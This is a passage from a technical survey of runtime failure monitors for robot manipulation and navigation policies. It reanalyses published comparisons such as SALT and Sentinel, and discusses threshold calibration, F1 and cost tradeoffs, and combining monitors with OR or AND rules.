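Exchangeability fails when successful rollouts start to differ from those in the calibration set. Hardware wear and sensor drift can cause this gradually, and *Foundational World Models* names both as reasons its guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment. The change can also be abrupt, as when Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel or changed its colour in physical tests, and bands calibrated on the ordinary scenes sometimes flagged every rollout. They suggest that the successful rollouts in the changed scenes were slower and jerkier, and that some perhaps should have counted as failures.

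Recalibrating in the new scene restores the bound, but the successful attempts it requires may be hard to collect. With the unfamiliar towel, the policy cleaned up the spill in 40% of 50 attempts. At that rate, collecting 19 successes would take about 48 attempts.

Another option is to include changed scenes in the calibration set from the start, as Rajaprakash and colleagues did. The bound then covers the mixture as a whole. If half of the calibration rollouts come from changed scenes, an overall FPR of 5% could mean 10% in those scenes and 0% in ordinary ones. Including changed scenes would also raise the threshold, so the monitor would miss more failures in ordinary scenes.

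A threshold can also adapt while the robot is in use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) bases its threshold on adaptive conformal inference, a method that corrects δ after each result. Applied to false alarms, the basic rule is

$$\delta_{n+1} = \delta_n + c\,(\delta - e_n)$$

where $\delta_n$ is the current setting, δ is the target, $c$ is a step size, and $e_n$ is 1 if the latest successful rollout triggered an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.02, a false alarm lowers the setting by 0.019, which raises the threshold. Each quiet success raises the setting by 0.001. Nineteen quiet successes therefore cancel one false alarm, and the long-run rate settles at one in twenty. This needs no assumption about how the conditions change.

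The long-run guarantee still allows dangerous periods. Suppose the monitor ranks 50 calibration scores and two false alarms come in a row. The setting drops from 0.05 to 0.012, which is below 1/51, the lowest setting that 50 scores can support. The threshold then becomes infinite, which turns the alarm off. The alarm comes back on only after eight successful runs, and the monitor misses any failure before then. A smaller step size avoids this but makes the threshold adapt more slowly. A team can also cap the threshold, but this gives up the long-run guarantee.

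Adjusting the threshold can't help if the score no longer distinguishes failures from successes in the new conditions. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* therefore also updates the failure score after each rollout, using only the rollout's outcome. It describes several related methods. AdaptNC adjusts both its score and its threshold using stored past data. ARMADA moves its threshold after both misses and false alarms, and TimelyDAgger uses an expert's feedback to learn when to hand over control.

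These updates depend on knowing whether an alarm was right, and the team can't observe that if the alarm stops the robot. If the team records every stopped rollout as a failure, the rule above will keep lowering the threshold until the robot hardly moves. Someone has to judge whether the stopped rollouts would have failed, or the team has to let a random sample of flagged rollouts continue where a failure would do no harm.

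## Comparing three monitors on the same tasks

Papers on failure monitors use different robots, policies and thresholds, so their error rates seldom show which kind of monitor works better. Jeong and colleagues compared three kinds on the same two simulated tasks: their reach-avoid monitor, SALT; an ensemble; and RewardSum, which uses a reward-sum score. In their results, SALT is clearly better on one task and roughly ties with the ensemble on the other, although the published figures make SALT look better there too.

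### What each monitor had to work with

In the navigation task, a vehicle drives at constant speed and controls only how fast it turns. It has 40 seconds to get through the narrow passage and come within half a unit of the requested point. In the manipulation task, the arm has 50 seconds to lift a red mug, a brown bowl or a red bowl. The vehicle's policy learned from 50 demonstrations for each of three destinations, and the arm's policy from 100 for each object.

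| | Ensemble | RewardSum | Reach-avoid (SALT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Variance of the actions of five policy copies | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Reach-avoid value |
| When it checks | At every step | Not stated | Before the robot moves |
| Alarm threshold, navigation | 2.5 | Not stated | 0 |
| Alarm threshold, manipulation | 0.0175 | Not stated | 0 |

For each test, Jeong and colleagues ran the policy from 1,000 random combinations of starting state and goal, and compared each success or failure with the monitor's output. They repeated this with ten random seeds. The published spreads are mostly about what 1,000 rollouts per seed would produce, so the total is roughly 10,000 rollouts per monitor and task.

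The monitors had different advantages. The ensemble could raise an alarm at any of up to 400 steps in navigation and 500 in manipulation, which gave it more chances both to catch a failure and to interrupt a successful run. The reach-avoid network was trained on simulated rollouts of the policy, including failures, while the ensemble was trained only on demonstrations. The test also defined success as reaching the goal without entering a forbidden state, which is what the reach-avoid network learned to predict. A team would need a good simulator to expect the same results.

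### The published shares and the real rates

These are the published results, in percent, with the sum of each row added.

| Task and monitor | "TNR" | "TPR" | "FPR" | "FNR" | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, Ensemble | 65.97 | 1.92 | 12.31 | 19.80 | 100.00 |
| Navigation, RewardSum | 53.35 | 5.95 | 4.87 | 35.78 | 99.95 |
| Navigation, reach-avoid | 57.00 | 37.34 | 1.28 | 4.38 | 100.00 |
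| Manipulation, Ensemble | 34.61 | 27.45 | 32.65 | 5.26 | 99.97 |
| Manipulation, RewardSum | 64.47 | 4.67 | 8.85 | 22.01 | 100.00 |
| Manipulation, reach-avoid | 61.21 | 13.23 | 13.23 | 12.33 | 100.00 |

Each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding, so these "rates" are shares of all runs. Jeong and colleagues define "TPR" as the case in which the monitor raises a flag and the robot would have failed, and they do not divide by the number of failures.

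The real rates can be calculated from the shares of all rollouts. For the reach-avoid monitor in navigation, the policy failed in 37.34 + 4.38 = 41.72% of rollouts, so the TPR is 37.34 / 41.72, or 90%. It succeeded in 57.00 + 1.28 = 58.28%, so the FPR is 1.28 / 58.28, or 2%. All the figures in the next table come from the same calculation and do not appear in the paper.

| Task and monitor | Rollouts that failed | Rollouts flagged | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
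| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, Ensemble | 21.7% | 14.2% | 9% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Navigation, RewardSum | 41.7% | 10.8% | 14% | 8% | 0.53 |
| Navigation, reach-avoid | 41.7% | 38.6% | 90% | 2% | 0.94 |
| Manipulation, Ensemble | 32.7% | 60.1% | 84% | 49% | 0.68 |
| Manipulation, RewardSum | 26.7% | 13.5% | 18% | 12% | 0.53 |
| Manipulation, reach-avoid | 25.6% | 26.5% | 52% | 18% | 0.67 |

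In navigation, the reach-avoid monitor caught far more failures than the other two and raised fewer false alarms, so it is the best choice regardless of which kind of error matters more.

In manipulation, the reach-avoid monitor and the ensemble differ in balanced accuracy by only 0.007, about as much as chance alone would produce with 10,000 rollouts each. The ensemble misses fewer failures than the reach-avoid monitor (about one in six, compared with nearly half) but interrupts more successes (nearly half, compared with fewer than one in five).

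Jeong and colleagues compare the monitors on manipulation tasks by adding "TPR" and "TNR". Because both are shares of all rollouts, their sum is accuracy, which is 74% for the reach-avoid monitor, 69% for RewardSum and 62% for the ensemble. But the policy succeeded in 74.44% of the reach-avoid monitor's rollouts, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have had the same accuracy. The two match because the reach-avoid monitor's correct alarms and false alarms each made up 13.23% of rollouts, so its alarms added as many errors as they removed.

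In navigation, the ensemble missed 91% of the failures in its test, and RewardSum missed 86%. The printed "FNR" values, which are joint shares, also reverse this order, at 19.80% for the ensemble and 35.78% for RewardSum. The ensemble's value is lower only because its test contained about half as many failures.

### Why the failure shares differ

The share of rollouts in which the policy failed differs between monitors on the same task, so the three monitors were not all tested on the same rollouts. RewardSum and the reach-avoid monitor have almost identical shares in navigation and differ by about one point in manipulation, which could be chance. The ensemble's share is 20 points lower than theirs in navigation and 6 to 7 points higher in manipulation. Two random samples of 10,000 rollouts would seldom differ by more than 1.5 points, so something besides chance must explain the ensemble's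 differences.

The ensemble may have been tested on different starting states from the other monitors. Its navigation results vary unusually little between seeds, and three of the four spreads are only 40 to 60% of what 1,000 independent random starts would give. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that its starting states were sampled differently.

Alternatively, the robot may have run a different policy in the ensemble's tests, such as the average of the five copies or a single copy other than the base policy. For the arm, Jeong and colleagues chose the version of the base policy with the highest success rate in trial rollouts. If the ensemble's copies were not selected this way, they could have failed more often. The average of five copies could also drive better than one copy, which would fit the lower failure share in navigation. The paper doesn't settle which explanation is right.

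A different failure share does not by itself change the TPR or FPR, because the TPR is calculated only from failed runs and the FPR only from successful ones. But different starting conditions or a different policy can make failures easier or harder to detect. One can gauge how much this matters by adjusting the ensemble's results to the reach-avoid monitor's failure share twice, once in the way most favourable to the ensemble and once in the least favourable.

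In navigation, this means turning 20 percentage points of successes into failures. Even if the ensemble had flagged all of these rollouts and raised no false alarms on the remaining successes, its balanced accuracy would rise only to 0.76, well below the reach-avoid monitor's 0.94. In manipulation, turning 7 points of failures into successes puts the ensemble's balanced accuracy anywhere from 0.63 to 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the reach-avoid monitor. The tie in manipulation is therefore much less certain than one would expect from the number of rollouts.

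The manipulation test may also have been harder for the reach-avoid monitor than for the others. Its value network was checked separately on starting states with values close to the alarm threshold, and its TPR of 54% and FPR of 18% there were almost the same as in this comparison. Jeong and colleagues write that they "once again" sampled random states, which could mean that they again chose states near the threshold. If so, these were the hardest cases for the reach-avoid monitor but not necessarily for the others, and its result understates how well it would do on ordinary starts. If they sampled freely instead, the network was about as inaccurate on ordinary starts as on the supposedly difficult ones.

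A smaller doubt concerns the 1.28% of false alarms in navigation. In the separate check of the network, missed failures made up 1.28% and false alarms 3.72%. If the comparison swapped these two cells, the monitor's TPR is 97% and its FPR 7%, close to the 97% and 6% in the separate check. But correcting the swap would also lower the failure share to 38.6%, which would no longer match RewardSum's. Balanced accuracy is about 0.94 or 0.95 either way, but the difference matters to a team worried about collisions, because the monitor misses 3% of failures if the cells were swapped and 10% if they were not.

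### Is the ensemble pessimistic and the reward sum optimistic?

Jeong and colleagues conclude that open-loop monitors are "overly pessimistic" and trigger unnecessary requests for help, while RewardSum is overly optimistic. The ensemble's results in manipulation fit the description of open-loop monitors, since it flagged 60% of rollouts when only 33% failed.

In navigation, the ensemble flagged only 14% of rollouts although 22% failed, so it raised too few alarms. Its main problem was that it flagged successes more often (16%) than failures (9%). As a result, 13% of the flagged rollouts would have failed, compared with 23% of the unflagged ones.

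The thresholds explain much of the difference between the two tasks. The vehicle's turning rate can range from −2 to 2. If all five copies stay within these limits, their variance cannot exceed 3.84, and the threshold was 2.5. When three copies turn one way and two the other, the variance passes 2.5 only if the two groups' turning rates, ignoring direction, average more than about 80% of the maximum. When one copy disagrees with the other four, the variance passes 2.5 only if that copy turns almost fully one way and the others turn almost fully the other way. The alarm might therefore go off when the vehicle could safely pass an obstacle on either side, but it would not go off when all five copies steer toward the same wall.

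For the arm, each action component ranges from −1 to 1 and the threshold was 0.0175. If the variance is averaged over the components, the alarm goes off at a typical standard deviation of 0.13, or 7% of the range. The vehicle's threshold corresponds to 40% of the range. The monitor is therefore much more sensitive on the arm, so it will naturally seem pessimistic there and not on the vehicle.

Jeong and colleagues tuned both thresholds by hand to keep missed failures and false alarms as low as possible. The ensemble was still wrong about 32% of the navigation rollouts and 38% of the manipulation rollouts. With thresholds too high to trigger any alarms, it would have been wrong about only 22% and 33%, so the chosen thresholds did not minimise total errors in these tests. They may have done so on other rollouts, or the team may have wanted to avoid a monitor that never raised an alarm.

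RewardSum does seem to underestimate how often the policy fails on both tasks. It flagged 11% of the navigation rollouts when 42% failed, and 14% of the manipulation rollouts when 27% failed. Changing the threshold to raise more alarms might not make them much more accurate. RewardSum's TPR was only about 6 points above its FPR on each task, so its alarms were not much better than random.

### How much the RewardSum result shows

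The gap between RewardSum and the reach-avoid monitor could come from how the two monitors combine what happens along a trajectory, as Jeong and colleagues suggest. It could also come from the reward, discount factor or threshold they gave RewardSum. The March 2025 revision of their paper states neither the reward nor the threshold. The conference version is due to become public in a US National Science Foundation repository on 25 October 2026, and anyone using RewardSum as a baseline should check whether that version gives these settings.

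Discounting is one possible cause of missed failures. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if a failure comes long after the state that made it unavoidable, its discounted value can become too small for a network to represent accurately. In SALT's navigation task, a collision after 20 seconds is 200 steps away, so a penalty of 1 would shrink to 0.13 at a discount factor of 0.99 and to 0.00004 at 0.95. However, the same paper found little difference between a discounted value function and a direct classifier on a vehicle of the same type, so this explanation for missed late failures remains a hypothesis.

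Other results show that learned value functions can be good monitors and are not always optimistic. In *Asking for Help*, Gokmen and Ho (2023) trained a value function together with a policy that opened latched doors. In more than 2,000 runs on real robots, it identified failures with a precision of 86% and a TPR of 81%. If half of those runs failed, the FPR would be 13%. The value function improved on a simple failure classifier by 10 percentage points.

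*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) describes a value function with the opposite bias. A network was trained to predict whether Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, would fall within 500 steps. The training used no discount and gave the network a fixed target for falls but none for success. The network then classified every state as unsafe, because predictions of a fall spread back from the falls to all other states and nothing in training pulled them towards safety.

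*TAIL-Safe* also avoids summing rewards. It uses a hand-designed reward that is at or above zero as long as the robot meets every known condition for success, such as keeping hold of the object. The value function estimates the lowest reward along the trajectory, so a later reward cannot cancel an earlier violation, just as in the reach-avoid value. This supports the argument for tracking the worst moment, but it doesn't show how much of RewardSum's poor result came from adding up rewards.

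### The F1-score depends on what counts as positive

The F1-score counts correct positives and both kinds of error but ignores correct negatives:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}$$

Swapping the positive and negative classes therefore changes the score. For the ensemble in manipulation, the printed score of 0.65 comes from treating success as the positive class: 2 × 34.61 / (2 × 34.61 + 32.65 + 5.26). Treating failure as the positive class gives 2 × 27.45 / (2 × 27.45 + 32.65 + 5.26), or 0.59.

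The choice of calculation also changes which monitor looks best. This table applies both calculations to all the manipulation results. The last two rows are hypothetical monitors for a policy that fails in 25.6% of rollouts.

| Monitor | F1, success positive | F1, failure positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| RewardSum | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Reach-avoid | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Never raises an alarm | 0.85 | 0 |
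| Always raises an alarm | 0 | 0.41 |

When success is the positive class, a monitor that does nothing ranks first and the ensemble ranks last. The ensemble ranks first when failure is the positive class, but part of its lead comes from the higher share of failures in its test. At a failure share of 25.6%, with the same TPR and FPR, its score would fall to 0.52, nearly the same as the reach-avoid monitor's 0.51.

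A failure monitor should be scored with failure as the positive class, because its purpose is to find failures. Even then, the F1-score gives equal weight to a miss and a false alarm, though the two are rarely equally serious for a robot.

### Which monitor costs less

A team can choose between the ensemble and the reach-avoid monitor in manipulation by putting a cost on each kind of error. Let $c_m$ be the extra cost of a failure that happens without an alarm, compared with one that the monitor catches, and let $c_f$ be the cost of interrupting a rollout that would have succeeded. If the policy fails in a share $p$ of rollouts, the average cost of errors per rollout is

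$$p\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,c_m + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,c_f$$

Setting this cost equal for the two monitors gives the ratio at which they break even:

$$\frac{c_m}{c_f} = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{FPR}_E - \mathrm{FPR}_R}{\mathrm{TPR}_E - \mathrm{TPR}_R}$$

Here $E$ is the ensemble and $R$ is the reach-avoid monitor. At a failure share of 25.6%, with unrounded rates, the ratio is 2.91 × 0.308 / 0.322, or about 2.8. The ensemble is the better choice if a miss is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and the reach-avoid monitor is better if it is less than that.

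A team can also use no monitor, or have a person step in on every attempt. The same formula applies to both options, with TPR and FPR both 0 for no monitor and both 1 for stepping in every time. The table shows which option is best under this formula, depending on how many false alarms are considered as bad as one miss.

| Policy's failure share | No monitor | Reach-avoid | Ensemble | A person every time |
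| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25.6% | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.8 | 2.8 to 9.3 | Above 9.3 |
| 10% | Below 3.1 | 3.1 to 8.6 | 8.6 to 29 | Above 29 |
| 2% | Below 17 | 17 to 47 | 47 to 157 | Above 157 |

Suppose a false alarm takes up one minute of a helper's time and a dropped mug takes up five. If the arm fails in a quarter of its attempts, the team should use the ensemble. If it fails in 10%, the reach-avoid monitor would waste less of the helper's time, and if it fails in 2%, having no monitor would waste the least. RewardSum is never the best option in manipulation, because whenever it saves time compared with having no monitor, the reach-avoid monitor saves more.

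These limits hold only if the TPR and FPR stay the same as the policy improves, and they may not. If a team fixes the failures that are easiest to detect, for example, the TPR will drop. A team should measure both rates again on the policy it plans to deploy.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* applies similar reasoning to its two-score monitor. When a failure could injure people or damage expensive equipment, the paper discusses letting either score alone raise the alarm, because the extra false alarms may be worth accepting.

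### When failures are rare, most alarms are false

The arm in these tests failed in 26 to 33% of rollouts. A robot in regular use should fail much less often, and then a much smaller share of the alarms will be correct. If a better policy failed in 2% of 1,000 lifts, there would be 20 failures and 980 successes. With the TPR and FPR from the manipulation tests, the monitors would give these results.

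| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 17 | 476 | 3% |
| Reach-avoid | 10 | 174 | 6% |

The helper would answer about 29 alarms for each real failure with the ensemble and about 18 with the reach-avoid monitor. In the original tests, 46% of the ensemble's alarms and 50% of the reach-avoid monitor's were correct. A person who keeps finding nothing wrong may well stop checking alarms carefully, and the share of failures actually caught would then be lower than the monitor's TPR.

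Catching more failures would not raise the share of correct alarms much here. If the reach-avoid monitor caught all 20 failures but kept its FPR of 18%, only about 10% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at its present TPR, its FPR would have to fall to about 1%. In navigation, the same monitor has an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 90%, so about 45% of its alarms would be correct at a 2% failure share.

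### What a single threshold leaves out

Each monitor in the comparison has one threshold per task, and so one TPR and one FPR per task. In manipulation, the ensemble has a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 49%, while the reach-avoid monitor has a TPR of 52% and an FPR of 18%. These figures don't show whether the reach-avoid monitor would still interrupt fewer successes than the ensemble if its threshold were set to catch 84% of failures.

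Adding or ignoring alarms at random gives a rough lower limit on how well a threshold change should perform. Flagging a random two-thirds of the rollouts that the reach-avoid monitor left unflagged would raise its TPR to 84% and its FPR to 73%. Ignoring a random 63% of the ensemble's alarms would lower its FPR to 18% and its TPR to 31%. Moving either monitor's threshold should do better than this if its score contains useful information about the affected rollouts. The published results don't show whether the reach-avoid monitor could reach 84% TPR with an FPR below the ensemble's 49%, or whether the ensemble could reach 52% TPR at 18% FPR.

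A full curve of TPR against FPR would answer both questions, but only one point on each monitor's curve is known. If we draw straight lines from that point to the two corners where a monitor never or always raises an alarm, the area underneath equals the balanced accuracy. This area is 0.68 for the ensemble and 0.67 for the reach-avoid monitor, and either full curve could be better. The cost limits above have the same weakness, because they compare the monitors only at the thresholds Jeong and colleagues used.

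Researchers can avoid some of this problem by setting all monitors to raise alarms equally often, as Menda and colleagues did when they compared the two rules in EnsembleDAgger. Sometimes the result is clear even without matching alarm rates. In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, one version of the monitor triggered the balancing policy least often and had the lowest rate of falls at every level of pushing, so no weighting of missed failures against false alarms would have favoured another version.

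SALT's comparison also does not report how early the alarms came. The reach-avoid monitor raises any alarm before the robot moves, while the ensemble may raise its alarm after the fingers have closed on the mug. *ReAP* accounts for this difference by averaging the time of the first alarm, as a share of the rollout's length, over all failed rollouts. It counts a missed failure as 1.

On that measure, the reach-avoid monitor would score 0.48 in manipulation, because it catches 52% of failures at time 0 and misses the rest. The ensemble misses 16% of failures, so it would get a better (lower) score only if its correct alarms came, on average, before 38% of the rollout. Even then, some of those alarms could have come too late to save the mug. To find out, Jeong and colleagues would have to record when each failure became unavoidable.

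## Choosing and combining monitors by type of failure

A monitor's true positive rate (TPR) averages over all the failures in a test, so it can change with the mix of failures even if the monitor stays the same. A robot hand that jitters above a mug is failing, and so is one that smoothly carries the mug to the wrong shelf, but few monitor scores rise in both cases. The best monitor for a policy therefore depends on how that policy tends to fail.

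### What each type of failure does to the scores

Agia and colleagues divide failures into erratic failures, in which the policy's successive plans conflict, and task-progression failures, in which the plans are consistent but don't complete the task. The second category covers very different events, so the table below splits it into three. The table also includes harmless novelty, which should not raise an alarm. The entries are based on how the scores work, so a particular monitor may do better or worse.

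| Situation | Ensemble disagreement | Action consistency | Novelty of observations | Value function or probe | Video model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erratic motion | Often alarms | Alarms | Alarms if the scene looks unfamiliar | Alarms if its training covered such failures | Late, with some misses |
| Confident pursuit of the wrong plan | Misses | Misses | Misses in a familiar scene | Alarms if its goal or training covers the mistake | Alarms if the mistake is visible |
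| Stalling | Usually misses | Misses until a running total passes the threshold | Usually misses | Alarms if it tracks progress | Alarms, but slowly |
| Lost contact or grasp | Usually misses | Alarms if the policy changes its plan | Alarms if the scene now looks unfamiliar | Alarms if its input shows the loss | Alarms if the camera shows the loss |
| Harmless novelty | Some false alarms | Few false alarms | Many false alarms | False alarms if the change affects its input | Few false alarms |

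Suppose an arm pushes against a box lid that won't fold. The policy chooses a different approach after each new image, so successive plans conflict and the consistency score rises. An ensemble may miss this if all its copies switch plans together. The video model in Agia and colleagues' system may miss it too, because it receives only about one frame per second.

When a robot hand carries the mug to the wrong shelf, each action chunk continues the previous one, the copies agree and the kitchen looks familiar, so detecting the mistake requires information about the requested task. A value function can take the requested goal as an input, and a video model receives the written instruction. A probe can learn to recognise the mistake if its training data include similar mistakes.

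A stalled robot produces nearly constant actions, so its plans are very consistent and a monitor that looks for inconsistent plans can miss the stall. The simplest way to detect stalling is a timer. If a team sets the time limit to the duration of the longest of 19 successful rollouts, a new success of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it, by the same ranking argument as in conformal calibration. A model that estimates task progress can detect the stall sooner.

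After a lost grasp, the consistency score depends on what the policy does next. If the hand goes back for the mug, the change of plan raises the score, but the alarm may be false because the robot is already recovering. If the empty hand continues to the shelf, the plans stay consistent, so the score stays low. Video models have trouble when the fingers hide the contact, as they did on the assembly tasks in *FailBench*. Many grippers report how far their fingers have closed, so a simple check can detect a hand that should be holding a mug but has closed completely.

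### Sentinel's results on erratic and consistent failures

Sentinel, built by Agia and colleagues, runs their consistency score, STAC, alongside a video model and stops the robot if either raises an alarm. Its evaluation is the clearest test of how a monitor's performance depends on the type of failure, because the team used sets of rollouts in which one type was common. When the box was an unfamiliar size, the arms tended to collide with it or its lids. In the cloth-covering task, the policy tended to let go of the cloth before reaching the object.

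Agia and colleagues gave the video model a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. They prompted it to write its own questions about the video, answer them and then judge whether the robot would finish in time. They queried it twice per rollout, using GPT-4o for the box task and Claude for the cloth task. On the cloth task, they took a majority vote over three prompts, two of which included examples of successful rollouts.

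This table shows the box-closing results for mainly erratic failures. The first two columns of rates combine familiar and unfamiliar box sizes.

| Monitor | TPR | TNR | TNR, unfamiliar sizes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STAC with MMD | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Denoising loss | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Embedding distance (CLIP) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, one image | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, video | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
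| Sentinel (STAC or GPT-4o with video) | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The embedding monitor flagged every successful rollout with an unfamiliar box. GPT-4o flagged every rollout when given only one image, perhaps because a half-closed box looks the same whether the robot is making progress or has failed. The denoising loss measures how badly the policy removes noise added to its own action chunk. It did almost as well as STAC here, but STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 0.90 on Push-T, where the policy can solve the task in several ways.

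Adding the video model to STAC lowered accuracy on these failures from 0.96 to 0.91, because the combination, Sentinel, caught 1 percentage point more of the failures but flagged 7 points more of the successes. Sentinel did much better than STAC when most failures were consistent. Across the cloth task and a version of the box task with mainly task-progression failures, STAC's TPR was only 44%, while Sentinel's was 93% with an FPR 7 points higher. The video model also adds delay, as GPT-4o took an average of 14.0 seconds to answer a video query, more than half of the 24 seconds allowed for closing the box. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because they consider task-progression failures less urgent.

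The mix of failures can therefore change which monitor catches more. On the cloth task, STAC caught 9% of the failures and the video model caught 79%. If half of a policy's failures were like those with the box and half like those with the cloth, STAC would catch 54% and the video model 78%. STAC would catch more only if over 76% of the failures were like those with the box. These estimates are rough because they combine rates from two tasks and two video models.

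### What ten failed attempts can show

Agia and colleagues also tested Sentinel on ten successes and ten failures of a real robot pushing a chair under a table. The policy tended to fail when the chair rotated away. This rotation affects the robot's plans and is easy to see on video, so both monitors should respond.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | 95% interval for the TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
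| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 44 to 97% |
| GPT-4o, video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 55 to 100% |
| Sentinel | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 69 to 100% |

The intervals are calculated from the counts using the binomial distribution, assuming independent rollouts. If STAC's true TPR were 44%, it would catch eight or more of ten failures about 2.5% of the time. If its true TPR were 97%, it would catch eight or fewer about 3% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

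The test also provides little evidence about whether the two monitors complement each other. Of the ten failures, STAC missed two and GPT-4o missed a different one. Even if their misses were independent, they would share only 0.2 misses on average.

### Combining alarms by OR or by AND

Sentinel combines its monitors with an OR rule, so it stops the robot if either monitor raises an alarm. An AND rule would require both to raise one. OR catches at least as many failures as the better monitor alone but adds false alarms, while AND reduces false alarms but also catches fewer failures.

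Suppose monitor A catches 70 of 100 failures and flags 10 of 100 successes, and monitor B catches 60 and flags 8. The result of combining them depends on how often they flag the same rollouts.

| Overlap between the alarms | OR: failures caught | OR: false alarms | AND: failures caught | AND: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 88 | 17 | 42 | 1 |
| As large as possible | 70 | 10 | 60 | 8 |
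| As small as possible | 100 | 18 | 30 | 0 |

An OR combination, which raises an alarm when either monitor does, misses a failure only if both monitors miss it. If the two monitors miss 30% and 40% of failures independently, the combination misses 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. If one monitor flags only rollouts that the other also flags, adding it does not change which rollouts are flagged. Two monitors that use the same camera may both miss failures that the camera doesn't show, so their errors may not be independent.

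OR works best when the monitors catch different failures but raise false alarms on the same successes. In the example, it could then catch all 100 failures with 10 false alarms. AND works best when the monitors catch the same failures but raise false alarms on different successes. It could then catch 60 failures with no false alarms. A team can tell which case applies by counting the failures and successes that both monitors flag.

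At fixed thresholds, OR and AND always have the same average balanced accuracy as the two monitors, because both rules flag any rollout that both monitors flag, and only OR flags a rollout that just one monitor flags. A and B have balanced accuracies of 0.80 and 0.76. If their alarms are independent, OR has 0.85 and AND has 0.71, so both pairs average 0.78. By the same counting, combining Sentinel's two monitors with AND on the box would have caught 99 + 77 − 100 = 76% of the failures and flagged 6 + 9 − 13 = 2% of the successes.

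A team should set thresholds according to whether it combines the monitors with OR or AND. Under OR, two monitors that each have an FPR of at most 5% can have a combined FPR of up to 10%. Limiting each to 2.5% keeps the combined FPR to at most 5%, but conformal calibration then needs at least 39 successful rollouts instead of 19. Sentinel's video model outputs only "ok" or "failure", so it has no threshold to calibrate, and the team has to measure its FPR on successful rollouts. Under AND, the combined FPR can't exceed the lower of the two monitors' FPRs, so both thresholds can be more sensitive.

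Recent monitors such as VLA-FAIL and *ReAP* use OR when their parts detect different problems. Others, such as FIPER, use AND because one of their signals also responds to harmless changes. Rolland, de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) apply AND in sequence, as *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) describes. When a novelty detector raises an alarm, a vision-language model looks at the marked part of the image and decides whether the change is harmless. Running the model only after an alarm saves computation, but the model can't catch a failure that the novelty detector missed.

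### PATCH and objects in the robot's path

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, use AND to detect objects that block the robot. Their monitor raises an alarm only if a change in the camera image meets three conditions:

1. It lies in the corridor that the hand will sweep through during the current action chunk.
2. It differs from what a model of normal rollouts predicts, after the monitor discounts areas affected by the robot's own movement.
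3. It lasts for several frames.

They tested this on 400 short windows from real rollouts of two tasks, folding a towel and placing a cup on a rack. This table shows the share of windows each monitor flagged in each of four situations, with 100 windows per situation.

| Monitor | Nothing changed | Harmless object outside the corridor | Brief obstruction | Lasting obstruction (should alarm) | Balanced accuracy |
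| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PATCH | 5% | 4% | 7% | 97% | 0.96 |
| FIPER-style | 3% | 26% | 39% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Change in image features | 9% | 12% | 97% | 98% | 0.80 |
| PCA-kmeans | 1% | 78% | 90% | 99% | 0.72 |
| RND with actions | 2% | 8% | 20% | 32% | 0.61 |

All five monitors raised few false alarms when nothing changed, so a test with only ordinary successes and lasting obstructions would have made PCA-kmeans look nearly perfect.

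In the ablations, restricting the image-feature score to the corridor reduced false alarms from 12% to 4% for harmless objects, but only from 97% to 91% for brief obstructions. Predicting how the scene should change lowered the rate for brief obstructions to 31%. Discounting the robot's own movement and requiring the change to last reduced it to 7%.

The benchmark's definition of a necessary alarm closely matches what PATCH measures, which is a lasting obstruction in the corridor. The 0.96 therefore shows that PATCH detects such obstructions well, but not that it detects failures in general. The benchmark contains no rollouts in which the policy drops a cup or pursues the wrong plan by itself. PATCH may miss a slipping cup because it discounts changes around the gripper and the object it holds. It also treats a hand that briefly enters the workspace as harmless, while a team worried about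 injuries might want the robot to stop.

Zhou and colleagues also ran 20 trials per monitor on real robots, which had to pause for an obstruction and resume once it was gone.

| Monitor | Correct alarm | Correctly resumed | Task completed | Time per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PATCH | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 18 ms |
| FIPER-style | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 4 ms |
| Vision-language model | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 2,850 ms |

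The alarm counts are too close to rank the monitors, but PATCH was much better at detecting that the obstruction had gone. A robot that pauses and resumes needs a score that falls when the danger has passed. STAC's running total never falls, so it would need a reset before it could be used to detect this.

### RAFAIL and the relationships between objects

Schneider and colleagues designed RAFAIL to ignore harmless novelty by monitoring pairs of objects, such as the gripper and a cup, or the cup and a bowl. For each pair, an RND detector compares the objects' 3D shapes and positions with those in successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task. Before deployment, a vision-language model compares images from the demonstrations and ranks how important each pair is at different stages. Smaller networks learn to predict this importance, so the vision-language model doesn't have to run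 on the robot. RAFAIL raises an alarm if any pair is both important and unfamiliar at that moment, which combines the signals with AND within each pair and OR across pairs.

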